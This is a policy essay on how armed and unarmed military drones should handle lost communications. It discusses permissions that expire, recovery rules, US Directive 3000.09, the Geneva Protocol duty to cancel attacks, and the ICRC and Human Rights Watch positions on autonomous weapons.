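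Someone also has to write these limits well. Petraeus and Flanagan complain that the US military has no joint doctrine for autonomous formations and has not told any major command to write it. In May, after the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare, they warned in The Hill that money without doctrine leads to waste, as summarized in Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026).

### Orders for people out of contact

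Commanders already write orders for subordinates they may be unable to reach. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) calls one form of this *conditions-based authorities*. A commander grants these powers in an approved plan, often for a limited time, so that subordinates can carry out the commander's intent. For example, a plan might let a wing commander choose targets from an approved list once the air operations center has been silent for six hours.

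The U.S. Air Force warns that subordinates without enough authority to act may be driven to exceed their limits, while those with more than the situation requires may produce "chaotic, uncoordinated operations". The danger of excess authority applies fully to uncrewed vehicles, since a hundred of them could act on the same permission at once. Too little authority is a less direct problem because software doesn't exceed its limits out of frustration, but operators might load looser limits than their commander intended if the approved ones made the vehicle useless.

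The precedent is also limited. The Air Force delegates these powers to human commanders, and it still prefers control through the air operations center. It also rejects decentralized execution based on bargains of the form "if this, then you can do that", and wants people to have enough latitude to deal with events that nobody predicted. Preset limits for software are bargains of that kind, so the doctrine supports delegation in advance but offers much less support for delegation to a machine.

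Gilmary Hostage, who had commanded the air component for US Central Command, made an earlier proposal with Broadwell in *Resilient Command and Control* (2014). They suggested that airborne controllers, such as the crew of an E-3 radar aircraft, should take over some of the air operations center's work after a predetermined time without contact. During a short break in contact, the controllers would follow the current air tasking order. If the break lasted more than a day, they and lower headquarters could begin carrying out a series of orders prepared in advance to cover several days.

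Those later orders would be based on older guidance. If planners wrote three daily orders from the same guidance, and it was 72 hours old when the first took effect, it would be 120 hours old when the third did. Guidance that old may be acceptable for a broad aim such as hunting launchers, but Hostage and Broadwell worried about old data and wanted users' systems to flag or filter out anything too old.

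This arrangement could help the hypothetical aircraft if the link failed between the air operations center and the airborne controller, because the controller might still hear the artillery battery's request and pass the new closed zone to the aircraft. If the link failed between the controller and the aircraft, the change of authority would make no difference.

In *Planning to Fail*, Major Jerome Limoge plans for the loss of the whole air operations center. He compares conditions-based authorities to the air commander's "last will and testament". Units that lost the center would first assess their own forces and carry out the last order they received, as far as they could. They would then look for other units they could communicate with, choose an interim commander and plan new operations together. Limoge would group units by whether they can communicate with one another, even if that means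 choosing a force 500 kilometers away over one 50 kilometers away.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes Devitt's 2023 proposal for "advanced control directives", which list bounded actions that an autonomous system may take in different scenarios. Devitt modelled them on the directives in which patients set out the care they want in case they later cannot speak for themselves. The comparison is good, though doctors who follow a patient's directive can examine the patient first.

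### Trials without communications

In its CODE program (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), the US military research agency DARPA tested aircraft that keep working without contact. Previously, a drone that lost communications reverted to its last programmed mission (DARPA, 2019). With CODE software, a group of drones could share information and divide up new tasks among themselves.

In early flights at China Lake, two teams of contractors each combined two real aircraft with four virtual ones. GovCon Wire's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) Phase 2 Flight Tests* reports that these groups of aircraft navigated without GPS, found and engaged ground targets, and adapted when they lost aircraft or met unexpected threats.

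A larger series of tests followed at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests with up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft. A human mission commander set the objectives, and the aircraft then lost communications and GPS for long periods. They searched for planned targets and others that appeared during the test, all protected by simulated air defenses. In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six real Tigershark drones flew four runs alongside up to 14 virtual aircraft. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft the software was meant for.

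DARPA reported that the aircraft kept to the intent of the mission plan and accomplished their objectives without live human direction. Its announcements do not include success rates or figures for how often the software chose a wrong target or crossed a boundary. In them, DARPA described surprises that came from the enemy, such as new threats and targets, but no case in which the aircraft's own side moved a boundary or gave another building protected status during the outage. The trials are therefore fairly good evidence that software can respond to changes its sensors detect, but they provide no evidence about changes that exist only in a headquarters database.

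More recent trials have tested parts of the same idea, often with someone still in command. On December 11, 2025, two BQM-177A jet drones defended assigned patrol stations against virtual attackers off California. Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Tests Two Autonomous BQM-177A Target Drones Defending Airspace* (2026) reports that a simulated F/A-18 fighter directed them as mission commander, while the human operator took no part in immediate tactical decisions. The Navy's announcement, in Seapower's *Navy Demonstrates AI-enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026), describes the event as a test of teamwork between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

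Other trials have involved weapons. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, an official said the tests confirmed that such aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously within limits a pilot sets. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone chose and bombed a target using a map drawn by people. Neither account establishes that the aircraft were out of contact, and a drone that relies on a map will act on any errors in it.

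The Navy has gone further in allowing vehicles to move on their own. Seapower's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026) reports that an uncrewed system navigated missions and landed aboard ships without GPS or pilot control. Engineers had checked the software that tracks the ship's motion indoors, using a scale model of a ship. Navigating this way is useful for getting a vehicle home under jamming, but it doesn't bear on whether the vehicle should attack anything on the way.

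Public evidence may be thin partly because there are too few suitable test ranges. Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* that most commercial firms can't get test space with the conditions their products might face in the field. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants to change that.

### Noticing that an order no longer fits

Unlike a vehicle following preset limits, a pilot who has orders to destroy a launcher but sees patients queuing at the building next door can infer that the map is out of date and hold fire. The U.S. Air Force relies on this kind of judgment when it asks that subordinate commanders have maximum latitude "when the original order no longer applies". The recognition software in Corbett's example searches for listed enemy systems, so unless someone has also trained it to recognize a clinic, it will find the launcher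 but not detect the patients.

Even researchers who favor delegation accept part of this. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a force that depends on continuous links is fragile, and that commanders should let machines make decisions within the commander's intent. But they reproduce an assessment in which only competence and risk acceptance suit machines without qualification. In that assessment, shared understanding, intent, orders and disciplined initiative suit machines only in some contexts, and mutual trust does not suit them at all.

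In *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* (2026), Major Greg Galey argues that air forces should share information closely while leaving decisions to people near the action. In the Battle of Britain, radar stations and observers fed a common picture to local sector stations, which decided when to launch fighters and where to send them. A vehicle that loses its link gains freedom to decide just as it stops receiving the common picture. Galey notes that Marine Corps planners expect communications to fail and try to build shared understanding beforehand. But planners can share only what they know before launch.

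Commander's intent can therefore replace some updates but not others. If a launcher had left its expected position, the intent would be enough to justify searching the next area. But a vehicle could not infer from the intent that a clinic had opened at 02:15. A human crew couldn't either, and would have to see the clinic or hear about it.

James Sturim, a retired Air Force colonel, wants machines to draw conclusions from silence, as soldiers do. In an essay in the Modern War Institute's *The Modern War Journal* (2026), he describes a vehicle waiting for a signal to proceed. If no signal came, it would weigh explanations such as a broken radio, an injured operator or an unexpected fight. It would test its equipment, try other channels and perhaps move, all within its preset limits.

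How much the software could learn from silence depends on what causes it. Suppose the ground line moves in 10% of hours, and the enemy jams in 80% of those hours, because jamming accompanies attacks, but in only 40% of the others. In an hour with jamming, the chance that the line has moved rises from 10% to 18% (0.08 divided by 0.44). Jamming is probably about as likely whether or not a clinic opens, so the software could learn almost nothing about the clinic from silence.

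The better reply to the objection is that a vehicle can check its orders against what its sensors detect. *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025) describes field tests of a ground robot that received missions in ordinary language, such as a report of a blocked bridge and an instruction to check it. The robot's software used sensor data to correct errors in the mission description, and one mission covered 1,200 meters. But the robot needed a network connection to query the language model that planned its actions, and when it lost communications in one run, it could not plan. A vehicle must therefore carry the software that detects mistaken orders if that software is to work under jamming.

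Planners can also write some limits as rules about what a vehicle's sensors detect. *A Mission Engineering Framework for Uncrewed Aerial Vehicle Design in GNSS-Denied Environments* (2026) simulates small drones searching for a person who has fallen off a ship. The drones must stay outside a safety buffer around the person's estimated position, so the buffer can move when the estimate changes. A military planner could write a similar rule to keep a vehicle's weapons away from any ambulance its camera detects.

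On the invented night, such rules would catch some changes and miss others. Ambulances or a marked tent might reveal the clinic, but a few staff unloading boxes in the dark probably would not. The battery's guns would show up on an infrared camera once they fired. If they opened fire at 03:15, the aircraft would still be 10 kilometers from the closed zone, with three minutes to turn. The ground line has no physical form, but the software might recognize friendly troops beyond the line's old position.

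A vehicle can more safely use its sensors to add a limit than to drop one. If its software misclassifies a delivery van as an ambulance, the vehicle misses a chance to attack. If it enters a closed zone because its camera detects no guns, it may fly over a battery hidden under nets. A vehicle that continues on its last orders could therefore use its sensors to tighten some limits that have become too loose, but it should usually obey limits that have become too tight until someone restores contact.

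## The case for narrowing permissions as information ages

The hypothetical aircraft's camera might never detect that a clinic has opened in the school. Under a *restrictive default*, which is meant for cases like this, a vehicle out of contact loses some of its permissions until contact or other evidence restores them, even if its sensors detect nothing wrong. A *permission* is an action the vehicle's software may carry out without new human input. Permission to move and permission to release a weapon are separate, so a vehicle can lose permission to attack and still fly and search.

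The proposal overlaps with the case for continuing, because Petraeus and Flanagan would also give vehicles time limits. An aircraft allowed to attack only until 06:00 loses that permission then. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a vehicle should give up before its time limit and what should trigger this. The software could withdraw permissions when the link drops, or each permission could expire at a set time unless someone renews it.

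### Losing permissions when the link drops

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argues for the first approach in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. His example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. It is working within limits that a commander has approved when its data link drops, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys confuse its sensors. The software correctly narrows what the weapon may do. Then one good position update arrives, or the link returns for a few seconds. If the software restores permissions by simply reversing the steps that removed them, the weapon may get all of them back after that one brief improvement.

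Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." The rule is stricter about restoring permissions than removing them because removing one without good cause wastes some of the weapon's time, while restoring one without good cause may lead the weapon to attack something that no reliable evidence supports attacking.

An invented example shows the problem with using the same threshold to block attacks and to allow them again. Every ten seconds, the software measures what share of the expected messages has arrived. Under the simple rule, it allows attacks at 50% or more and blocks them below that. Under the slower rule, it also blocks attacks below 50%, but allows them again only after readings have stayed at or above 65% for 30 seconds.

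| Seconds | Messages received | Simple rule | Slower recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | Allowed | Allowed |
| 10 | 45% | Blocked | Blocked |
| 20 | 55% | Allowed | Blocked |
| 30 | 48% | Blocked | Blocked |
| 40 | 60% | Allowed | Blocked |
| 50 | 42% | Blocked | Blocked |
| 60 | 70% | Allowed | Blocked |
| 70 | 75% | Allowed | Blocked |
| 80 | 78% | Allowed | Blocked |
| 90 | 80% | Allowed | Allowed |

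The simple rule changes the weapon's permission six times in a minute, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". The slower rule changes it twice. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds *hysteresis*. A home thermostat uses it to keep the boiler from switching on and off every few seconds when the room is near the set temperature.

An enemy could exploit flapping by pausing its jammer for ten seconds while a decoy is in view, and so influence when the weapon may fire. Intermittent jamming can also be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate.

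A slow recovery rule adds little delay when the link is healthy. Suppose the software requires six good readings in a row, one every ten seconds, and the readings are independent. If 95% of readings are good, the average wait is about 72 seconds. If only half are good, it is 21 minutes. Real jamming comes in bursts, so the figures would differ, but requiring an unbroken run still makes the wait much longer on a marginal link than on a sound one.

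### What a vehicle must have before it gets a permission back

Oktenli wants designers to list the conditions that must be met before the software may take each kind of action. The list for navigating might include only a working position estimate. The list for attacking could add a confirmed target identity, agreement between different sensors, recent data and the locations of protected sites. When one item fails, the vehicle loses only the actions that depend on it.

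A weapon that may no longer attack could therefore still navigate, watch an area, track a target, relay messages for other units or fly to a designated place. Some targets might even remain open to attack if several independent onboard sensors gave matching identifications, while others would need outside confirmation. He also points to these remaining tasks in response to the objection that an enemy could protect an area simply by jamming it.

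Before restoring a permission, the software could require good evidence over a set time, confirmation from an independent source, a new decision by an operator, or some combination. Oktenli does not propose one standard for all weapons. A short-range system defending against many incoming missiles can't wait as long as a loitering munition near civilians.

He also wants the software to tie each permission to the evidence behind it. In the invented case, the aircraft might receive permission to attack a launcher based on a particular image, target track, position estimate and version 14 of the no-strike list. The software would store the identifiers of all four with the permission and compare them with the current ones just before weapon release. If version 15 had arrived in the meantime with the clinic on it, the comparison would fail and the software would have to check the target again.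 If the software had stored only a "yes", it could still treat the old approval as valid after the new list arrived.

A restored link shows only that messages can get through, so the aircraft should not regain permission to attack until it has acknowledged the current no-strike list.

Oktenli proposes the rule and explains how to test it, but reports no trial. Testers would jam the weapon in pulses, feed it decoys and plot its permissions throughout the attack. They would check whether it gave up permissions at the declared point, whether it regained them too early and whether old evidence survived a change of version. According to Oktenli, US test procedures already call for electronic attack and degraded operation, but do not include the weapon's permissions over time as a standard measurement. A useful addition would be to change the no-strike list at headquarters while the link is down.

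A rule based only on evidence aboard the vehicle still cannot detect a missing update. If version 15 never arrives, the image, the track, the position and the stored list all stay the same, and the comparison succeeds. The same happens when the link is working but no one has sent the new list yet.

### Permissions that run out

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, studied a similar problem in computers that keep copies of files from a central server. A copy saves time, but it becomes outdated when someone changes the original. The server could tell each computer to discard its copy, but a disconnected computer would not receive the message.

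A *lease* lets a computer rely on its copy of a server's data for a fixed term, which the computer can ask to extend before it ends. If the computer cannot reach the server, its right to use the copy lapses at the end of the term, without a message withdrawing it. The equivalent for a vehicle is a *validity period*, the time for which a constraint or permission holds before someone must renew it.

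Gray and Cheriton found that with leases, failures reduce performance but do not make the data incorrect, as long as the failures are "non-Byzantine", meaning that a machine may stop or fall silent but does not send false information. Jamming is a failure of this kind, but a forged renewal from an enemy is not, so a vehicle also has to check that each renewal is genuine.

If someone wants to change a file before a lease has ended, the server keeps the guarantee by asking the leaseholder for approval or delaying the change, according to a set of reading notes on *Leases*. A computer that has lost contact can delay a change only until its lease ends. The notes give 10 seconds as an example of an efficient term, so the delay can be short.

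The artillery battery could use a lease this way. Suppose the aircraft's permission to fly in the airspace above the guns ends at 03:15. Even if controllers cannot reach the aircraft, they know it should be out by then, and the battery can plan to fire from 03:15. Some risk remains because a faulty aircraft might not leave, but the controllers no longer need an answer from the aircraft to close the zone.

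A lease gives the clinic much less protection, because it only limits how long the aircraft can act on an outdated list, and patients may arrive before the permission expires. If headquarters renewed a 30-minute permission at 02:10 and the link then failed, the aircraft could attack using the old list until 02:40, 25 minutes after the clinic opened.

Leases would also help a headquarters share out work. Some later computer systems used them to decide which machine controlled shared data, so that another could take over if the first stopped responding. An air operations center could likewise assign a kill box to a second aircraft once the first aircraft's permission had expired.

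### What each permission has to include

A start time lets staff send a permission before it takes effect. The technician who loads the aircraft at 21:30 on Monday can include Tuesday's airspace order, marked to begin at 06:00. Without that start time, the software might apply Tuesday's corridors on Monday night.

A permission should expire at a stated time of day, because a duration counted from receipt would let a delayed message extend it. If a controller issues a 30-minute permission at 01:40 and a relay delivers it at 02:00, it should expire at 02:10. An aircraft that started counting on receipt would keep operating under it until 02:30. For a weapon that takes several minutes to reach its target, the permission should also cover the expected time of impact.

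A version number, like those on US controllers' bulletins, ties the permission to a particular set of limits. It also keeps an old message from replacing a newer one if a relay or an enemy resends it.

A ground station with no link to headquarters could still reach the aircraft and keep renewing its permissions from an old no-strike list for hours. Each renewal should therefore include when the list's owner last confirmed the list. Because airspace limits and no-strike entries come from different headquarters, the aircraft might need two confirmations, and its permission to attack should end when the first one expires.

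The vehicle also needs to know the time. If its clock may be slow by up to *e* seconds, the software has to stop *e* seconds before the stated end:

latest safe time on the vehicle's clock = end of permission − *e*

An ordinary clock that drifts by 20 parts per million gains or loses about 0.3 seconds in four hours, which hardly affects a permission that lasts for minutes. False satellite time signals are a much bigger danger, since a vehicle whose clock was set back by an hour would treat a permission as valid for an hour after it expired. The software could compare satellite time with its internal clock and reject any sudden jump.

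Finally, planners have to decide what the vehicle does when a permission expires. Software can lock a weapon fairly simply, but ending permission to use a block of airspace is harder because an aircraft cannot stop in midair. If it is 10 kilometers inside the block and flies at 200 kilometers an hour, it has to start leaving three minutes before the permission expires. It also needs somewhere to go, and both returning and circling can have drawbacks.

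European Union rules for small civil drones offer a partial parallel. They require the operator to make sure, before takeoff, that the zone data in the drone's geo-awareness function is up to date. This function warns the remote pilot when the drone may breach a restricted zone. Updating before takeoff suits a half-hour flight within the pilot's sight, since few zones will change in that time and the pilot can land when the warning sounds. It covers much less of the risk on a ten-hour flight beyond radio range.

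### Bombers that turned back

The best-known military precedent is a procedure that Strategic Air Command, which ran the US nuclear bomber force, adopted in the late 1950s. It was first called "fail-safe" and later "positive control". After a warning of attack, bombers could take off and fly toward the Soviet Union as far as a set point. Crews turned back there unless they received a coded order to continue and confirmed that it was authentic.

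The bombers had standing permission to fly but needed separate permission to attack. Commanders could therefore launch them early, when a warning might still be false, without committing to nuclear war. If its radio failed, a bomber would miss an order to attack rather than attack by accident.

The bomber precedent supports separating movement from attack, but the lack of an order meant something different for bomber crews than it does for a drone. In peacetime, most warnings were likely to be false, so the absence of an order was good evidence that nobody wanted an attack. A drone hunting launchers during a war loses its link mostly because of jamming or hills, and its commander probably still wants the launchers destroyed. A mistaken nuclear attack would also have been far worse than a mistaken strike by one drone. A commander could therefore accept the bomber rule in full and still let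 a drone attack some targets without a new order.

### One armed aircraft over four hours

The table below illustrates how both triggers apply to the invented aircraft, now carrying weapons. It does not reproduce any armed force's rules. The link fails at 02:00 on Tuesday, just after headquarters has confirmed all the stored limits. Planners have made weapon permissions valid for 10 minutes and permission to use the search area valid for 60 minutes. How long these periods should be depends on the consequences of the lost missions.

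| Time out of contact | Movement and sensing | Weapon release | Changes the aircraft has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes (02:00) | Searches the valley, records video and relays messages | May finish attacking a target that an operator has already selected, but may not select another | None |
| 10 minutes (02:10) | Continues the search | Not allowed | None |
| 60 minutes (03:00) | Leaves the search area for a reserved block of airspace, with its camera and relay still on | Not allowed | The clinic has opened |
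| 240 minutes (06:00) | Flies home on a route in Tuesday's airspace order, which it carries | Not allowed | The clinic has opened, the battery's new zone has closed, and Monday's order has expired |

The first restriction applies when the link is lost, and the rest apply as time out of contact increases. *Time out of contact* is measured from the last confirmed update, which may have come before the link failed. If headquarters had last confirmed the limits at 01:50, the weapon permission would have expired ten minutes later, at 02:00, just as the link failed.

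The 10-minute limit ends attacks five minutes before the clinic opens, but only because the example uses convenient times. If the clinic had opened at 02:05, the aircraft could still have finished an attack next door. The move at 03:00 depends less on luck. On its original course, the aircraft would enter the battery's closed zone at 03:18, but by then it is heading for the reserved block. Airspace staff agreed before takeoff to keep that block clear, and they know to expect the aircraft there.

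If contact returned at 03:20, the aircraft would first collect the changes it had missed and check its route against them, and could then resume the search. It would regain permission to attack only after the link had been stable for a set time, the current no-strike list was aboard and an operator had approved restoring it. Under Oktenli's rule, planners could let the aircraft recover some permissions sooner than others.

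### What the US directive requires

The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires testing and training that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete an engagement within the period, area and other limits its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. Before formal development of a weapon that needs senior approval, three senior officials must verify that the design meets this requirement.

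In *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated copy of the directive, Scharre (2023) points out that the geographic limit was new. He led the working group that drafted the original policy, which limited engagements only in time. He concludes that the department cannot field an autonomous weapon with no bounds in time and space.

A change of verb in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* may matter for a vehicle out of contact. The 2012 version required a weapon in this position to end the engagement or "seek" human input before continuing, while the 2023 version requires it to "obtain" that input. A weapon with a dead radio can seek input but cannot obtain it, so under the newer wording it must end the engagement.

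The requirement applies when a weapon cannot stay within its limits, and it sets no maximum age for them. An aircraft with an outdated map could attack a launcher beside the new clinic and still comply with every boundary in its memory. If the commander had made a 10-minute validity period one of the operational constraints, the directive would support the restrictive default directly, because the software could no longer complete an attack within its limits after 02:10. Without such a period, the directive offers much less guidance on stale constraints than it might appear to. It also does not cover unarmed vehicles, such as a reconnaissance drone with an old airspace map.

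The 2012 version had a clause about lost communications for *semi-autonomous* weapons, which may engage only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was aboard an uncrewed vehicle and its communications failed or became degraded, it was not allowed to choose and attack new targets on its own, though it could still attack a target an operator had selected earlier. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, gives the example of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that could pursue a selected target after losing its data link.

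The clause is not in the 2023 text. The Department of Defense kept communications degradation and jamming only in its list of possible causes of failure. Scharre, who limited his comments to the most significant changes, did not mention the deletion.

The deletion may have changed less in practice than it seems to. The 2012 clause described weapons that could go through the ordinary approval process, and anything outside that description needed approval from three senior officials. In the 2023 version, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous for this purpose only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when its link fails has such a mode, so it would normally need senior review too, unless it fell under an exception such as defending a base against incoming missiles. But designers now have to work out from the definitions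 what the 2012 text stated explicitly about lost links.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized other changes, noting that "sufficient confidence" is weaker than the earlier promise to "ensure" that weapons work as intended, and that the deputy defense secretary can still waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. It also objected to a new sentence in the definition of failure, which says that minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets". That sentence is compatible with a restrictive default that temporarily removes some permissions, but it would be harder to reconcile with a rule that disarmed every vehicle at the first sign of jamming.

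### The revision ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war (the defense secretary) until September 3 to issue it and required a review every year after that. No new version seems to have become public by early December, although the department could have finished one without releasing it. Until one appears, the 2023 text is the best public guide to US policy.

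Some signs suggest looser rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that an earlier order on contracts with AI companies implied that the Defense Department would reassess its existing restraints. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger a hurried rewrite of the rules posed to US troops and allies. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgment over the use of force.

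*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for a broader update to the policy, which would treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. If that definition extended to the software that stores limits and determines when permissions lapse, testers would have to examine that software along with the drone.

A White House memorandum requires the new directive to be consistent with a policy that military AI must be robust and controllable. The policy defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the conditions a system was built for, which favors vehicles that keep working under jamming. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which nobody can do while the link is down. The drafters could meet both demands by letting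 a vehicle that has lost its link keep searching after its permission to attack has expired, but the memorandum leaves that choice to them.

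## The case against attacks that cannot be called off

A validity period shortens the time a vehicle may attack while out of contact, but does not eliminate it. Some lawyers and humanitarian organizations object even to this shorter time, arguing that a weapon should not choose and strike targets when no person can intervene, or should do so only within tight limits on time, area and target type. Their argument is about weapon release, so it hardly applies to an unarmed drone that flies home on an old map.

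### The duty to cancel or suspend

The argument starts from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Paragraph 2(b) requires a force to call off or pause an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or has special protection, as medical units do, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

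The clinic in the school could trigger the duty in either way. If the aircraft's software mistook an ambulance for a rocket launcher, the target would be protected. If the software correctly identified a launcher parked next door, the launcher would be a lawful target, but someone would have to weigh the danger to the patients against the value of destroying it. An attack on the launcher that was proportionate at 02:00, when the school was empty, might be disproportionate at 03:00, when patients were inside.

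Suppose the link fails at 02:00, headquarters adds the clinic to the no-strike list at 02:40, and the aircraft attacks the launcher at 03:00. The danger is apparent at headquarters but not aboard the aircraft, and the treaty does not specify to whom it must be apparent.

The duty to cancel or suspend the attack can hardly fall on the software. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, puts legal obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines". The duty therefore depends on what people know, and people at headquarters know about the clinic but have no way to act on it. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to those with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack, and on that reading nobody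 breaks the rule at 03:00.

That is probably the right answer for 03:00, since it is hard to blame an officer for failing to send an order that no radio could carry. Taken alone, though, it has the odd result that the less control a force has over its weapons, the less often the duty applies to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization most closely associated with the laws of war, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon. A commander who could have used a drone with a working link therefore has to justify choosing one without it.

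### Which states the rule binds

More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Ukraine. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan and Türkiye are not parties either.

The ICRC also regards the duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. It states the customary rule a little more loosely than the treaty does, as a duty to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack. The treaty's sentence on cancelling does not contain "feasible".

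The United States has disputed the method behind the ICRC's study of customary law, but accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions to protect civilians. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* treats cancelling or suspending an attack because of new information as one such precaution. The US has also joined weapons protocols that define feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible, given all the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. The ICRC uses the same definition. An American and a British commander could therefore disagree about where the duty comes from and still reach the same answer about the aircraft at 03:00. They would be more likely to disagree about what was feasible before takeoff.

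### The Red Cross position

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention after a person activates it. Its sensors respond to something that matches a general *target profile*, such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle. The definition excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or that lock on to a target a person has already chosen. It also excludes a loitering munition that loses its data link while pursuing the target its operator selected.

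Armed forces already use weapons that fit the definition, such as ship guns that shoot down incoming missiles. According to the ICRC, most are used where there are no civilians, many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human supervisor who can stop them. An aircraft that hunts launchers without a link in an inhabited valley has none of these features.

Much of the ICRC's case depends on when an attack begins, which lawyers dispute. If the attack begins when the aircraft's sensors pick out a launcher, the duty to cancel covers only the last few seconds or minutes. The ICRC holds that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because no human makes a legal assessment after that. That person must therefore assess every strike that could follow, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, and account for reasonably foreseeable changes.

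The ICRC maintains that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, citing the continuing duty to cancel an attack as proof. Information has to be current up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. The ICRC's position directly challenges the proposal by Petraeus and Flanagan, whose geographic boundaries, time limits and abort criteria are all instructions issued in advance.

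Even so, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes a treaty that would prohibit only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. It would restrict the rest by target type, area, duration, scale and situation. In its longer legal paper, the ICRC would confine these remaining weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present, which would rule out using them in the valley.

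The target limit allows attacks only on *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, location or intended purpose, and can quickly stop being lawful targets. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and is back in purely civilian use before the strike. A purpose-built rocket launcher should qualify as a military objective by nature, but a farm truck with rockets bolted to it is a much harder case, because an identical truck without rockets may belong to a family fleeing the fighting.

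The ICRC wants users to be able to monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time. If a weapon does not allow this, the ICRC says it must have a self-destruct or self-neutralization mechanism and a backup that ends its autonomous operation once it no longer serves its purpose. This leaves room for some attacks by weapons that are out of contact, for example against warships in a stretch of sea with no other traffic. The ICRC also thinks the duty to take precautions may sometimes require a commander to choose a weapon that can be deactivated quickly over one that cannot.

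The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines is an old precedent for tying a weapon's power to its owner's control. It banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control. That hour worked much like a validity period, and the mine had to become harmless by the end of it without being sent a message.

### The Human Rights Watch position

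Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the Stop Killer Robots coalition, wants a treaty based on the standard of *meaningful human control*. The treaty would ban weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without such control, ban those that target people, and require such control over all others. Beyond the problem of outdated information, the group argues that machines cannot make the judgments the law requires, that killing people based on sensor data violates their dignity, and that victims may find no one to hold responsible.

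*New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes elements that could make up human control of a weapon, none of which is enough by itself. The user should understand the surroundings and what the weapon might identify as a target. The weapon should be predictable and let a person intervene after activation. There should also be limits on where and when it operates and what it may attack.

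When an aircraft is out of contact, its operator can no longer intervene, and the operator's understanding of the surroundings becomes increasingly outdated. The aircraft can still keep to its limits of time, area and target. Human Rights Watch does not say how far one component of its standard can make up for the loss of another, so the standard clearly rules out an open-ended search but is less clear about a ten-minute search of an empty field.

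### The UN talks

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal.

The expert group's draft of December 2025 contained several measures that would apply directly to a vehicle out of contact. Under the draft, states "should" limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake on its own. They should also ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in good time "and/or" has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself. Because of the "and/or", an aircraft that nobody could reach might comply if its permission to attack expired automatically. The draft set no maximum duration or area.

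Another clause would have barred the system from significantly modifying its own mission parameters without human intervention. Its drafters were probably thinking of software that loosens its limits or learns new targets during a mission. The clause, if read literally, could also cover an aircraft that adds a no-strike circle around an ambulance it has just detected, though that change might not count as significant.

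In August 2026 the ICRC complained that the July draft had dropped the restriction to military objectives by nature, and asked states to restore it. The ICRC still considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, in part because the draft prohibited the use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

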